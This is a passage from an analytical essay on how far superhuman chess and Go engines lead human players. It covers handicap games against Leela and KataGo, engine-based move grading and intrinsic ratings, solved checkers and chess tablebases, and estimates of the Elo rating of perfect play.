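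The conversion fails badly when used to estimate the engine's strength in even games. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even against Leela at knight odds in classical chess. Adding 210 points for the missing knight would give Leela an even-game rating of only 2810, lower than Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. Yet Kaufman is confident that the knight-odds network would beat any human in every game from the normal position, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. One draw in 5,000 games would imply a lead of about 1,600 points.

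A less extreme estimate leads to the same conclusion. The rating chain through Rybka put Stockfish at about 3,550 on the human scale. If Leela were also at that level, playing without a knight would lower its rating by about 950 points in classical chess. (Leela is somewhat weaker than Stockfish, and the odds bots search only briefly, so the true loss may be smaller.) By Kaufman's estimates, giving up a rook instead of a knight lowers the rating by only about 200 points more. With his more recent piece values, 3 for a knight and 4 for a rook, the loss is more than 300 Elo per point of material for the knight and about 200 for the step up to a rook. The 70-point rule may be useful for comparing large handicaps, but it can't be extended back to no handicap.

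The time control makes the conversion even harder. Kaufman also collected Leela's online rook-odds games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, most of them played with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2,909, compared with 2,321 in Jerusalem.

| Rook-odds games | Average human rating | Leela's score | Leela's performance rating |
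|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, mostly 3'+2" | 2714 | 44½ out of 59 | 2,909 |
| Classical, 90'+30" | 2166 | 22 out of 31 | 2,321 |

The same bot, playing without the same rook, is a fair match for players almost 600 points apart. Sampling error alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 450 to 730 points. Kaufman says the usual estimate for the difference in quality between blitz and classical play is about 500 points, and he suspects that giving odds widens it. There are too few games here to confirm that, especially if the young players in Jerusalem were underrated.

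The gap exists mainly because Leela takes only a second or two a move in either case, so nearly all the extra time goes to the human. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* adds that time is worth more to the side with the extra piece, and concludes that anyone who can win at slow speeds has a "fair time control". The margin could then be given in minutes instead of pieces. Kaufman suggested 10'+5" for Nakamura at knight odds. Another forum member objected that the extra time would have to make Nakamura 338 points stronger than at 3'+2", and Kaufman agreed that tripling the time was probably worth only about 200. But he thought a match at that speed would at least be close, given the early resignations.

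Human ratings are also a poor guide to results at odds. At queen-for-knight odds, Leela's performance rating at 3'+1" was about 2,582 on FIDE's blitz scale, yet even players with higher ratings lost to it, apart from Xiong. Xiong said that playing many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, sees no reason why the best player in ordinary chess should also be the best at huge odds in bullet, where mouse speed matters. In Jerusalem, Leela had a performance rating of 2,417 against titled players and 2,321 overall. Kaufman says this is because Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when it is still far behind, and weaker players are more willing to accept. A single performance rating can't describe results that depend on the opponent in this way.

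### Why stones are worth more to stronger players

A stone has no fixed value in Elo points, so two stones isn't necessarily a smaller margin than the 1,500 rating points that separated AlphaGo Zero from the best humans. A smaller problem is that the two figures come from different engines and different years.

An 18-point lead matters little between beginners, who can lose 40 points in a single fight and win them back in the next. Professionals make far smaller mistakes. Morse describes a typical loss to an engine as a slow grind, in which the human gives up a fraction of a point at a time and occasionally two or three. When players rarely make large mistakes, the one who is behind has little chance of catching up.

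A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the engine gains an average of 18 points over the human during a game, so that a two-stone handicap is exactly fair, and that this gain is normally distributed across games. In an even game with full komi, the human wins only if the engine's gain is below zero. The table shows how often that happens for different standard deviations, which are invented for illustration.

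| Standard deviation of the engine's gain | Human wins in even games | Engine's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 38% | 83 |
| 25 points | 24% | 204 |
| 12 points | 7% | 458 |
| 5 points | one in about 6,300 | 1,519 |

The fair handicap is two stones in every row, while the Elo lead ranges from 83 to more than 1,500. A player who is two stones stronger than another could therefore also lead by 1,500 rating points, if their results varied very little from game to game.

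Shin's third game, in which he lost only 7 points of his opening lead, fits that possibility rather badly. If KataGo gained 18 points on average, Shin would do that well in about one game in 70 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and in almost one in five with a standard deviation of 12. But KataGo's average gain against Shin could also be smaller than 18, and three games aren't enough to determine both the average and the spread.

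The points lost in a handicap game may also be a poor guide to how an even game would go. Morse notes that a loss of 7 points would have made the game close even if Shin had started with only the advantage of moving first, without komi, but he doesn't believe it would have been close. Shin could give up part of his lead to simplify the position, whereas in an even game he would have had to fight.

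*SAI (2019)* tested three strong Go networks on a 9×9 board by giving their opponents extra points. When the networks played themselves, a four-point handicap reduced their share of wins as Black to less than 2% on average. Against two weaker networks, they still won more than 29% of their games as Black with handicaps of up to six points. A small handicap could therefore decide a game between equals but not make up for a large difference in skill. The experiment did not pair two equally weak networks, so it did not directly test whether four points matter less between weak players.

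Between two perfect chess players, the one missing a knight would always lose, so the knight's value in Elo points is infinite. Between two players who move at random, it is worth very little because neither knows how to use the extra piece. For real players, its value is somewhere in between. As the handicap grows, weaker humans can score evenly against Leela, and each further piece is worth fewer Elo points at their level. This would explain why giving up the first knight lowers Leela's rating much more than going from a knight handicap to a rook handicap.

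## Can engines grade human moves and give a margin that way?

Unlike handicap games, grading moves doesn't require the human and the engine to play each other. A strong engine goes through a player's recorded games and estimates how much each move worsened the position compared with the best move it can find. The average loss per move can then be used to compare players who never faced each other, such as champions of different centuries. If the grading engine could also grade a superhuman engine's games, the difference between the human's average and the superhuman engine's would be a margin.

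Grading also gets more data out of each game. Regan (*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, 2012) remarks that a chess professional might consider 50 games in a year a lot. At 40 moves a game, those games give only 50 results but 2,000 decisions to grade.

### Counting the loss

Chess engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *VAM* (2026), a paper on training AI models to play chess, gives the usual formula, with both values taken from the point of view of the player who moves:

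loss = max(0, value before the move − value after it)

Here is an invented example of five moves by one player.

| Move | Value before | Value after | Loss in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| 2 | +25 | +5 | 20 |
| 3 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 4 | +15 | −85 | 100 |
| 5 | −80 | −80 | 0 |

The total is 120 centipawns and the average is 24. Most of it comes from the fourth move.

In Go, an engine such as KataGo can estimate the final score, so it can measure how many points each move loses. A professional whose five moves lose 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.15 points has an average loss of 0.15. Over 120 moves that adds up to 18 points, about what Shin Jinseo's two-stone handicap was worth. The losses from chess moves don't add up as neatly, because a game has only three possible results.

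How much a given loss matters also depends on the position. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) points out that giving up 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position, but changes nothing in a position that is already overwhelmingly won. Researchers therefore often convert evaluations into estimated winning chances before comparing them, or leave out positions that are already decided.

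### Who was the best world champion?

*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the method to compare the 14 classical world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty, a free chess engine, analysed more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. The best result in a single match was Kramnik's average loss of 0.09 pawns a move against Kasparov in 2000.

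Capablanca tended to play simple positions, in which everyone makes fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko devised a measure of complexity and used it to estimate how each champion would have done if all had faced equally complex positions. Kramnik came first in that estimate.

Crafty's rating was only about 2620, lower than that of many of the players it was grading. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) objected that the study only showed which champion played most like Crafty. By the same method, Crafty would be the best engine, and stronger engines would tend to rank lower the more they differed from it. He also gave examples of moves that Crafty misjudged. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty scored it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

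Guid and Bratko replied that a weak referee can still rank players correctly, and gave a simple model. A player finds the best move with probability p, the referee finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that are equally tempting. If their mistakes are independent, the player and the referee agree with probability:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

With q at 70% and n at 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with the referee 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. These agreement rates are far below the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly. The 70% player gains no advantage from being exactly as accurate as the referee.

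The reply assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose the referee finds the best move in 70 positions out of 100. A perfect player agrees with it in those 70. A closely related engine might find the best move in 65 of them, repeat the referee's mistake in 20 of the other 30, and find the best move in five more. That engine finds the best move in only 70 positions but agrees with the referee in 85, so it scores higher than the perfect player. Riis's objection is therefore strong when the players are engines with weaknesses similar to the referee's, and weaker when they are people.

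Later evidence supports Guid and Bratko's view for human players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared Stockfish's choices at 15 different search depths with the moves of online players rated from 1100 to 1900. At every depth, Stockfish matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker ones.

Guid, Perez and Bratko addressed the question of Crafty's strength in 2008. Guid and Bratko describe the results in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, along with those of a 2011 study that used stronger engines. Capablanca stayed first and Steinitz last at every search depth, and the rough ranking was much the same with the engine Rybka 3. When champions were close, their order depended on the engine. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher.

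The size of the losses was much less stable than the ranking and changed with the engine and search depth. In one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching to the same depth gave values from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns. One reader calculated from Kasparov's average loss of 0.129 that Crafty should gain a pawn on him every eight moves, which was absurd. Guid and Bratko answered that the scores only measure how far a player's choices differ from the grading engine's. That is enough to rank champions, but a margin also depends on the size of the difference.

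### From errors to ratings

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tried to put the losses on the Elo scale. Their method looks at every reasonable move in a position, because finding the best move is easy when it stands out and hard when several moves are almost as good. For each move i, δ is its loss compared with the best move. The model turns this loss into a weight y, and the weights into the probabilities p that a particular player chooses each move:

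y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

p_i = p_best^(1 / y_i), with all the probabilities adding up to 1

The number s is the player's sensitivity. A player with a small s notices small differences between moves. The number c is consistency, which governs how reliably the player avoids poor moves.

Before applying the formula, Regan and Haworth shrink losses in lopsided positions with a logarithmic scale. A pawn lost from a level position counts as 0.69, while a pawn lost by a player who is three pawns ahead counts as 0.29. They found that this scale matched how human errors vary with the state of the game.

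Take an invented position with only three moves, whose losses on this scale are 0, 0.10 and 0.50. With the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 2700 and 1600, the model gives:

| Move | Loss δ | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 68% | 60% |
| B | 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.7% | 8% |

The weaker player finds the best move almost as often as the stronger player but chooses the bad one about 11 times as often, so the weaker player's expected loss is about twice as large (0.071 versus 0.035).

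To fit the model, Regan and Haworth collected games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number, with at least 5,000 positions for each level. Rybka 3 was the referee. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

| Players' rating | Agreement with Rybka's first choice | Average loss, scaled |
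|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1700 | 44.5% | 0.131 |

The fit is close, though players rated 1800 did slightly better than those rated 1900. A rating of 2600 also meant about the same quality of play in the late 1970s as in the late 2000s, with an average loss of 0.061 in the first period and 0.064 in the second.

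Such a table converts a player's moves into an intrinsic rating, the Elo rating of people who typically play that well. The 2011 paper fitted only averages and left the error bars for later work. In a reply to readers of *Truth From Zero?*, Regan puts the error bars at 200 points or more either way for nine or ten games. That is not much better than a performance rating, which is uncertain by roughly 250 points either way after five wins and five losses.

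Rating estimates based on hundreds of moves have such wide error bars because strong and weak players choose the same move most of the time. Between ratings of 1700 and 2700, agreement with Rybka rises by only about 1.2 percentage points per 100 rating points. In a sample of 300 moves, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to about 250 rating points. The size of the players' mistakes adds information, but not enough to make an estimate from ten games precise.

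An intrinsic rating has one great advantage over a performance rating for measuring the margin. It stays finite even when a player wins every game, because the player's moves still have an average loss.

Regan also reports that the method appears to lose resolution above a rating of 3,100, which forces him to use deeper searches. Every human is rated below that level and the leading engines are rated above it, so the method works for humans but becomes unreliable for those engines.

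### When the player is stronger than the referee

Suppose a referee values a rook move at +40 centipawns and a quiet bishop move at +10, but the bishop move wins by force in a line too deep for the referee's search. A stronger player who chooses the bishop move gets a loss of 30, and a weaker player who chooses the rook move gets 0. Even if the referee's evaluation jumps once the bishop move is on the board, the formula changes the negative loss to zero, so the stronger player gets no credit for seeing further. No player can score better than one who always plays the referee's top choice.

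Regan graded ten of AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish in 2017. He used two engines, Komodo 11.2 and Stockfish 8, the version that had played the match. Both ran on much weaker hardware than Stockfish had in the match, but they searched at least 100 million positions for each move.

| Referee | Player | Agreement | Average loss in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | AlphaZero | 59.5% | 0.019 |
| Komodo | Stockfish | 68.5% | 0.027 |
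| Stockfish | AlphaZero | 57.2% | 0.023 |
| Stockfish | Stockfish | 72.1% | 0.024 |

Agreement rates made Stockfish look clearly better than AlphaZero in ten games that Stockfish lost. AlphaZero's rates were also barely higher than the 56.3% at which humans rated 2700 matched Rybka's moves. The judging engines and the positions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but no one would guess from them that AlphaZero was hundreds of points stronger than those humans.

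AlphaZero's average loss per move was 30% lower than Stockfish's when Komodo graded the moves, but only 4% lower when Stockfish graded them. Regan suspected that AlphaZero's losses might look small because it won every game. DeepMind had picked the ten games for publication, and he considered them too few to support a conclusion.

A modern engine largely removes the problem when the players are human. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) uses Stockfish 16, which is far stronger than any of the players it grades. But there is no stronger engine to grade Stockfish. A copy given more time to search would catch some mistakes but share most of the original's misjudgments, and proven results exist only for positions with few pieces. A human's average loss therefore measures how far the human's moves fall short of Stockfish's, but not how far Stockfish's moves fall short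 of the best ones.

### Hard positions and difficult opponents

An average also depends on which positions a player faced. *Ailed* (2026) finds that players rated about 1100 lose more per move when they are behind. A player who is well ahead usually has several good moves. In a one-sided match between an engine and a human, the engine would therefore get easier positions than the human, which would make the difference in average loss larger than the difference in skill. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for difficulty in 2006, but in later work they still describe the problem as not completely resolved.

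Strong players deliberately make positions hard for their opponents, and average loss doesn't account for this. Riis argues that in an objectively drawn position, no move that keeps the draw is better than another in any absolute sense. The best choice depends on how likely the particular opponent is to go wrong. When Leela Chess Zero starts without a knight and avoids an exchange to confuse a grandmaster, a conventional referee engine marks the move as an error even if it wins the game.

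The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The player in the five-move example lost 100 centipawns on one move, but someone who lost 24 on every move would have the same average. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength*, the Stockfish developer Tord Romstad has argued that practical strength depends mainly on the quality of a player's worst moves, rather than the best or average ones. If so, two players with equal averages could have different results.

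### Human play since engines became superhuman

The method is most useful for tracking the same kind of player over time, because the same engine can grade every period and its biases partly cancel. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021. Half were by the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65, and the rest were by their opponents.

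The quality of the top players' moves mostly rose from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, then levelled off and dipped at the very end. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. The top group's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, but any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate. Neural-network engines had produced no marked improvement among the best players by 2021.

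In Go the change was much more sudden. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. According to Slashdot's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, decision quality stayed fairly uniform for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and Shin and colleagues found that this novelty was associated with the improvement.

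Bilalić and colleagues describe two other studies that strengthen the case that engines caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. In one, the quality of moves began to rise after a free engine of the new type came out in 2017. It rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. The other study compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such engines, with players who did. The players in the army showed no significant improvement.

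Part of the gain may come from copying engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. If a professional has memorised an engine's opening moves, a similar engine will give those moves excellent marks. The moves may well be better than the old ones, but the marks don't show whether the professional would find good moves in an unfamiliar position.

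In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top players could learn something from an engine and apply it to new positions. They looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that described AlphaZero's games better than human games. They used each remaining pattern, or concept, as the basis for a set of chess puzzles.

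The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Each first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper reports their scores without names:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
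| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. Because the pawn had advanced, a later queen sacrifice worked that would otherwise have lost.

The four participants together solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the participants may just have learned to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the same program supplied both the lessons and the correct answers. The low initial scores don't measure the margin either, because Schut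 and colleagues drew the concepts from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

If even world champions can learn from engines, the margin can also change because humans improve. Suppose professionals cut their average loss from 0.15 to 0.12 points a move by studying with a Go engine that never changes. Over 120 moves they would save 3.6 points, a fifth of the 18 points that two stones are worth. The engine's margin over them would shrink by those 3.6 points, so a figure for the margin needs the date of the human play as well as the engine's version number.

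## How far above humans could perfect play be?

Engines keep improving, but none can do better than perfect play. If best play by both sides leads to a draw, a human who makes no losing mistake will draw even against a perfect opponent. The share of games in which humans manage this limits how far any opponent could lead them in even games. Nobody knows that share for full-sized chess or Go. Computers have worked out the correct result for some simpler games and for chess positions with few pieces, so researchers can compare human play with perfect play directly in those cases.

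### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so they worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions.

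The forward search could skip most of the game because a single White reply that holds the draw is enough to show that a Black move doesn't win. Of roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, the proof needed only 19. The work began in 1989 and, even in the final year, used an average of 50 computers.

Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, came close to perfect play. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and the reporter Kenneth Chang writes that Tinsley won every tournament he played in from 1950 until at least 1990. In 1992 he narrowly won a world championship match against Chinook, the program built by Schaeffer's team. Illness forced him to abandon the 1994 rematch, and he died eight months later.

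A perfect program may have only a very small lead over a nearly perfect human. If a human drew 49 games out of 50 against a perfect opponent and lost the other, they would score 49%, a gap of only 7 Elo points. Tinsley's record doesn't prove that he was this good, because he compiled it against humans, who could miss his mistakes. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* adds that opponents played dull games against him in the hope of a draw, which made him less likely to lose. Schaeffer and colleagues say that Chinook was much stronger than every living player by 1996, so Tinsley's closeness to perfect play was unusual.

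### Human errors in solved chess endings

According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, chess has at least 10^40 positions, about 20 billion billion times as many as checkers. Only chess endings have been solved. Databases called tablebases give the proven result of every position with few pieces.

A program builds a tablebase backwards. It first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. Any position from which a player can move to one of these is a win. A position is lost if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats these two steps until it can't mark any more positions, and the rest are draws. Because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, the program has to build the tables for those positions first. The tables for seven pieces take up more than 100 terabytes, and a chess game starts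 with 32 pieces.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used six-piece tablebases to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by players in international tournaments. A tablebase is never wrong, which removes the main weakness of grading moves with an engine. A move counted as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move in them can be a blunder.

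They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away the result, β is 0.9. A simple model fits the data well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, which gives:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these rates:

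| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Blunders became rarer as ratings rose, but the position mattered more than the player. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased blunders more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in each of these positions, so they had nothing to gain by giving it up on purpose.

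The data on time come from amateur games with three minutes per player. The blunder rate rose sharply when a player had less than about ten seconds left, but hardly changed above that. Players also blundered more on the moves they spent longest on, probably because they found those moves hard.

To compare the three influences, Anderson and colleagues had a program predict whether a player had blundered, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. It was right 75% of the time given only the difficulty of the position, 55% given only the players' ratings, and 53% given only the time left.

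In endings with six or fewer pieces, the margin between humans and perfect play is the human blunder rate. That rate can't be extended to the rest of the game, because most positions have far more than six pieces and many games finish before reaching an ending. It also depends heavily on which positions the players get, so an opponent who steers the game towards difficult ones can make the same human look much further from perfect play.

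### Do self-play programs reach perfection?

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can find the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

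In sample games on square Chomp boards, the program found the winning move every time there was one. A player can win on a square board simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying the opponent's moves. This method fails on boards with one extra column, and the program played much worse on them. Kong and colleagues also trained a version with the solver's best moves as additional training targets. Each version played itself 60 times in each game.

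| Game | Perfect games, self-play only | Moves matching the solver | Perfect games, with solver's help | Moves matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 | 61% | 34 | 95% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 | 47% | 60 | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 | 79% | 0 | 85% |

The Connect Four test is stricter than the definition of perfect play used here. Its solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. But the self-play program also made mistakes that changed the result. In 117 of the 814 positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play, that player went on to win.

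Such reversals also damage training. When both sides misjudge a position in the same way, the opponent can fail to exploit a losing move, and the network then learns from the game's result that the move was good. The solver's help shows that the Chomp networks could play much better than they had learned to through self-play. Even so, the version that played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 board found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

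These were small programs, and Kong and colleagues trained each version only three times. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, self-play brought the largest Connect Four networks to within just 10 Elo points of a perfect player.

Strong chess engines trained by self-play have similar blind spots. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero struggles to find the winning move because the choice depends on parity, meaning whether some number is odd or even. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in a puzzle after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single first move. These examples prove that Leela isn't perfect, but they don't show how many games it would lose through such errors, because the researchers chose the positions for their difficulty.

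### What drawing rates imply for chess

No one has proved that chess is a draw, though most experts believe it. If it is, a strong enough engine should be able to draw some of its games against any opponent. Suppose it always scores at least s per game, whoever it plays. Then no opponent can lead it by more than:

400 × log10((1 − s) / s)

Regan used this idea in *Truth From Zero?* to estimate that perfect play would be rated no higher than 3,500 or 3,600. He assumed that a top engine of 2017, with slight random variation in its moves, would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. If Stockfish, with a TCEC rating of 3,226, scored 15% against a perfect player, that player would be rated 301 points higher, at 3,527. If it scored 10%, the perfect player would be rated 3,608.

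Regan describes the assumption as the engine drawing two or three games in every 20, but that score of 5–7.5% would put the ceiling at about 3,660–3,740. For a ceiling of 3,500–3,600, the engine has to draw four to six games in 20.

The next table gives the ceiling for other drawing rates, assuming the engine loses every game it doesn't draw. The last column uses 3,550, the human-scale estimate for Stockfish 17.1 based on Kaufman's figures for Rybka.

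| Games drawn against perfect play | Largest possible lead | Ceiling for an engine rated 3,226 | Ceiling for an engine rated 3,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 798 | 4,024 | 4,348 |
| 10% | 512 | 3,738 | 4,062 |
| 20% | 382 | 3,608 | 3,932 |
| 30% | 301 | 3,527 | 3,851 |
| 50% | 191 | 3,417 | 3,741 |
| 80% | 70 | 3,296 | 3,620 |

A stronger engine should draw more often against a perfect player, so the two columns can imply the same ceiling at different drawing rates. If the ceiling is 3,600, Stockfish 17.1 would have to draw about 86% of its games against a perfect player. If the estimate of 3,550 for Stockfish is right, a ceiling of 3,500 is too low.

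Regan's assumption about the 2017 engine can at least be tested. He points out that any program that scored more than 90% against the slightly randomised Stockfish would refute it. He made a similar argument in 2020, after a reader mentioned that David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, thought the program could keep improving for 50 years. Regan replied that if the existing AlphaZero could score 25% against any strategy, further training could never raise its rating by more than 200 points.

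He also bases his estimate on a separate trend: as players' ratings rise, their average loss per move falls in an almost straight line, which he extends to the rating where the loss would be zero. A straight line through the six averages given earlier, for players rated 1700 to 2700, reaches zero at about 3400. Regan's later results with stronger engines also tended to be below 3500.

This extrapolation goes hundreds of points beyond any human in the data. A reader also raised much the same objection as Riis, that the line might simply lead to the grading engine's own rating. Regan answered that two strong engines gave similar results, but this counts against the objection only if they don't share misjudgments.

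In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, gives a higher estimate. He argues that chess is a draw and that a player rated around 4,000 could always draw. Most of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, and it contains no calculation that leads to 4,000. The belief that chess is a draw supports the existence of a ceiling but doesn't establish where it is. For the ceiling to be 4,000, Stockfish 17.1 would have to draw only about 14% of its games against perfect play.

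Around 2010, a reader of Friedel's article estimated the rating of perfect play at about 3,800, and he now thinks 3,700 may be closer. He extrapolated from how draws between engines became more common as their ratings and thinking time increased. That at least uses data, but draws between two similar engines may be weak evidence of how either would do against a perfect opponent.

At his record rating of 2,882, Carlsen would draw about one game in 18 against a perfect player rated 3,500, one in 32 against one rated 3,600, and one in 300 against one rated 4,000. But if the knight-odds Leela would concede only one draw in 5,000 games to any human, in line with Kaufman's judgement, its lead of 1,600 points would put it at about 4,480 on the human scale, far above all of these estimates of perfect play.

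Kaufman's judgement and Regan's ceiling can both be right, but only if rating leads don't add up along a chain of players. That could happen if an engine would lose to a perfect player much more often than its results against humans suggest, or if humans find draws much harder to get than engines do.

### Why perfect play has no single rating

A perfect player never makes a move that worsens its result, but it may have many moves that preserve it. If it offered a draw on every move, it would still be perfect, and its rating would be close to that of the opponents who accepted. In the comments on Regan's article, Peter Gerdes objected more generally that a player seeking the highest rating should choose the moves most likely to make its opponents go wrong, which the definition of perfect play doesn't require.

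The formula for human blunders shows how much the choice could matter. Imagine two perfect players who each get a drawn ending against a tournament player and continue it for 30 moves. One keeps choosing positions with a blunder potential of 0.3 and the other positions with a potential of 0.9. Assume that a single blunder loses the game and that the blunders are independent:

(1 − 0.0043)^30 = 0.88

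(1 − 0.0826)^30 = 0.075

The human draws 88% of the games against the first perfect player and 7.5% against the second. The first player therefore leads the human by 42 Elo points and the second by 563, although neither makes a mistake. A real opponent couldn't control the difficulty so completely, and players can answer one blunder with another, but the example shows why a blunder rate of zero doesn't determine a rating.

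Anderson and colleagues mention that, when choosing between drawing moves, picking the one that gives the opponent fewer problems could be considered a kind of blunder. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a consistent skew in human results from chess positions that engines assess as equal, which also suggests that equal positions can be harder for one side.

Regan replied that his estimate doesn't depend on a perfect player. He estimates that no possible strategy, including one designed to set traps, could score more than 85–90% against the slightly randomised Stockfish. The randomness keeps an opponent from repeating one winning game. For example, Stockfish might choose randomly between two equally good moves but always play a move that was clearly best.

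This answers the objection when Stockfish is the opponent, because a limit on all strategies covers both the careless perfect player and the cunning one. But the 10–15% is still an assumption, and no finite number of matches can test every strategy. Gerdes found it hard to believe that an engine could play so many games without a losing mistake, given how often engines disagree about the best move. The limit is also restricted to leads over Stockfish. A strategy designed to beat humans might lead them by more than its lead over Stockfish plus Stockfish's lead over humans.

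### How many stones could a perfect Go player give?

In Shin Jinseo's practice games against the Go engine KataGo, the break-even handicap was between two and three stones, so the best possible opponent could give him at least that much. How far KataGo is from perfect play is still a guess.

In April 2020, several amateurs in the forum thread *“Indefinite improvement” for AlphaZero-like engines* discussed how far Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero, was from perfect play. Two of them, gennan and moha, gave rough guesses that were not based on measurements. For the sake of a calculation, gennan supposed that Leela Zero was one rank, or about 14 points, short of perfection, while moha thought the gap was probably a few stones at most. Adding these guesses to KataGo's margin over Shin would mean that a perfect player could give Shin a handicap of between three and perhaps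 six stones. This total may be too high, because KataGo has trained for years since then and should have closed part of the gap.

They also tried to convert the distance into Elo points. If the komi is a whole number set so that perfect play gives a tie, a player who loses one point in every second game against a perfect opponent will tie half the games and lose the other half, scoring 25%. An average loss of half a point per game therefore corresponds to a gap of about 200 Elo points. On this reasoning, one point is worth at most 400 Elo, and a 14-point rank at most 5,600.

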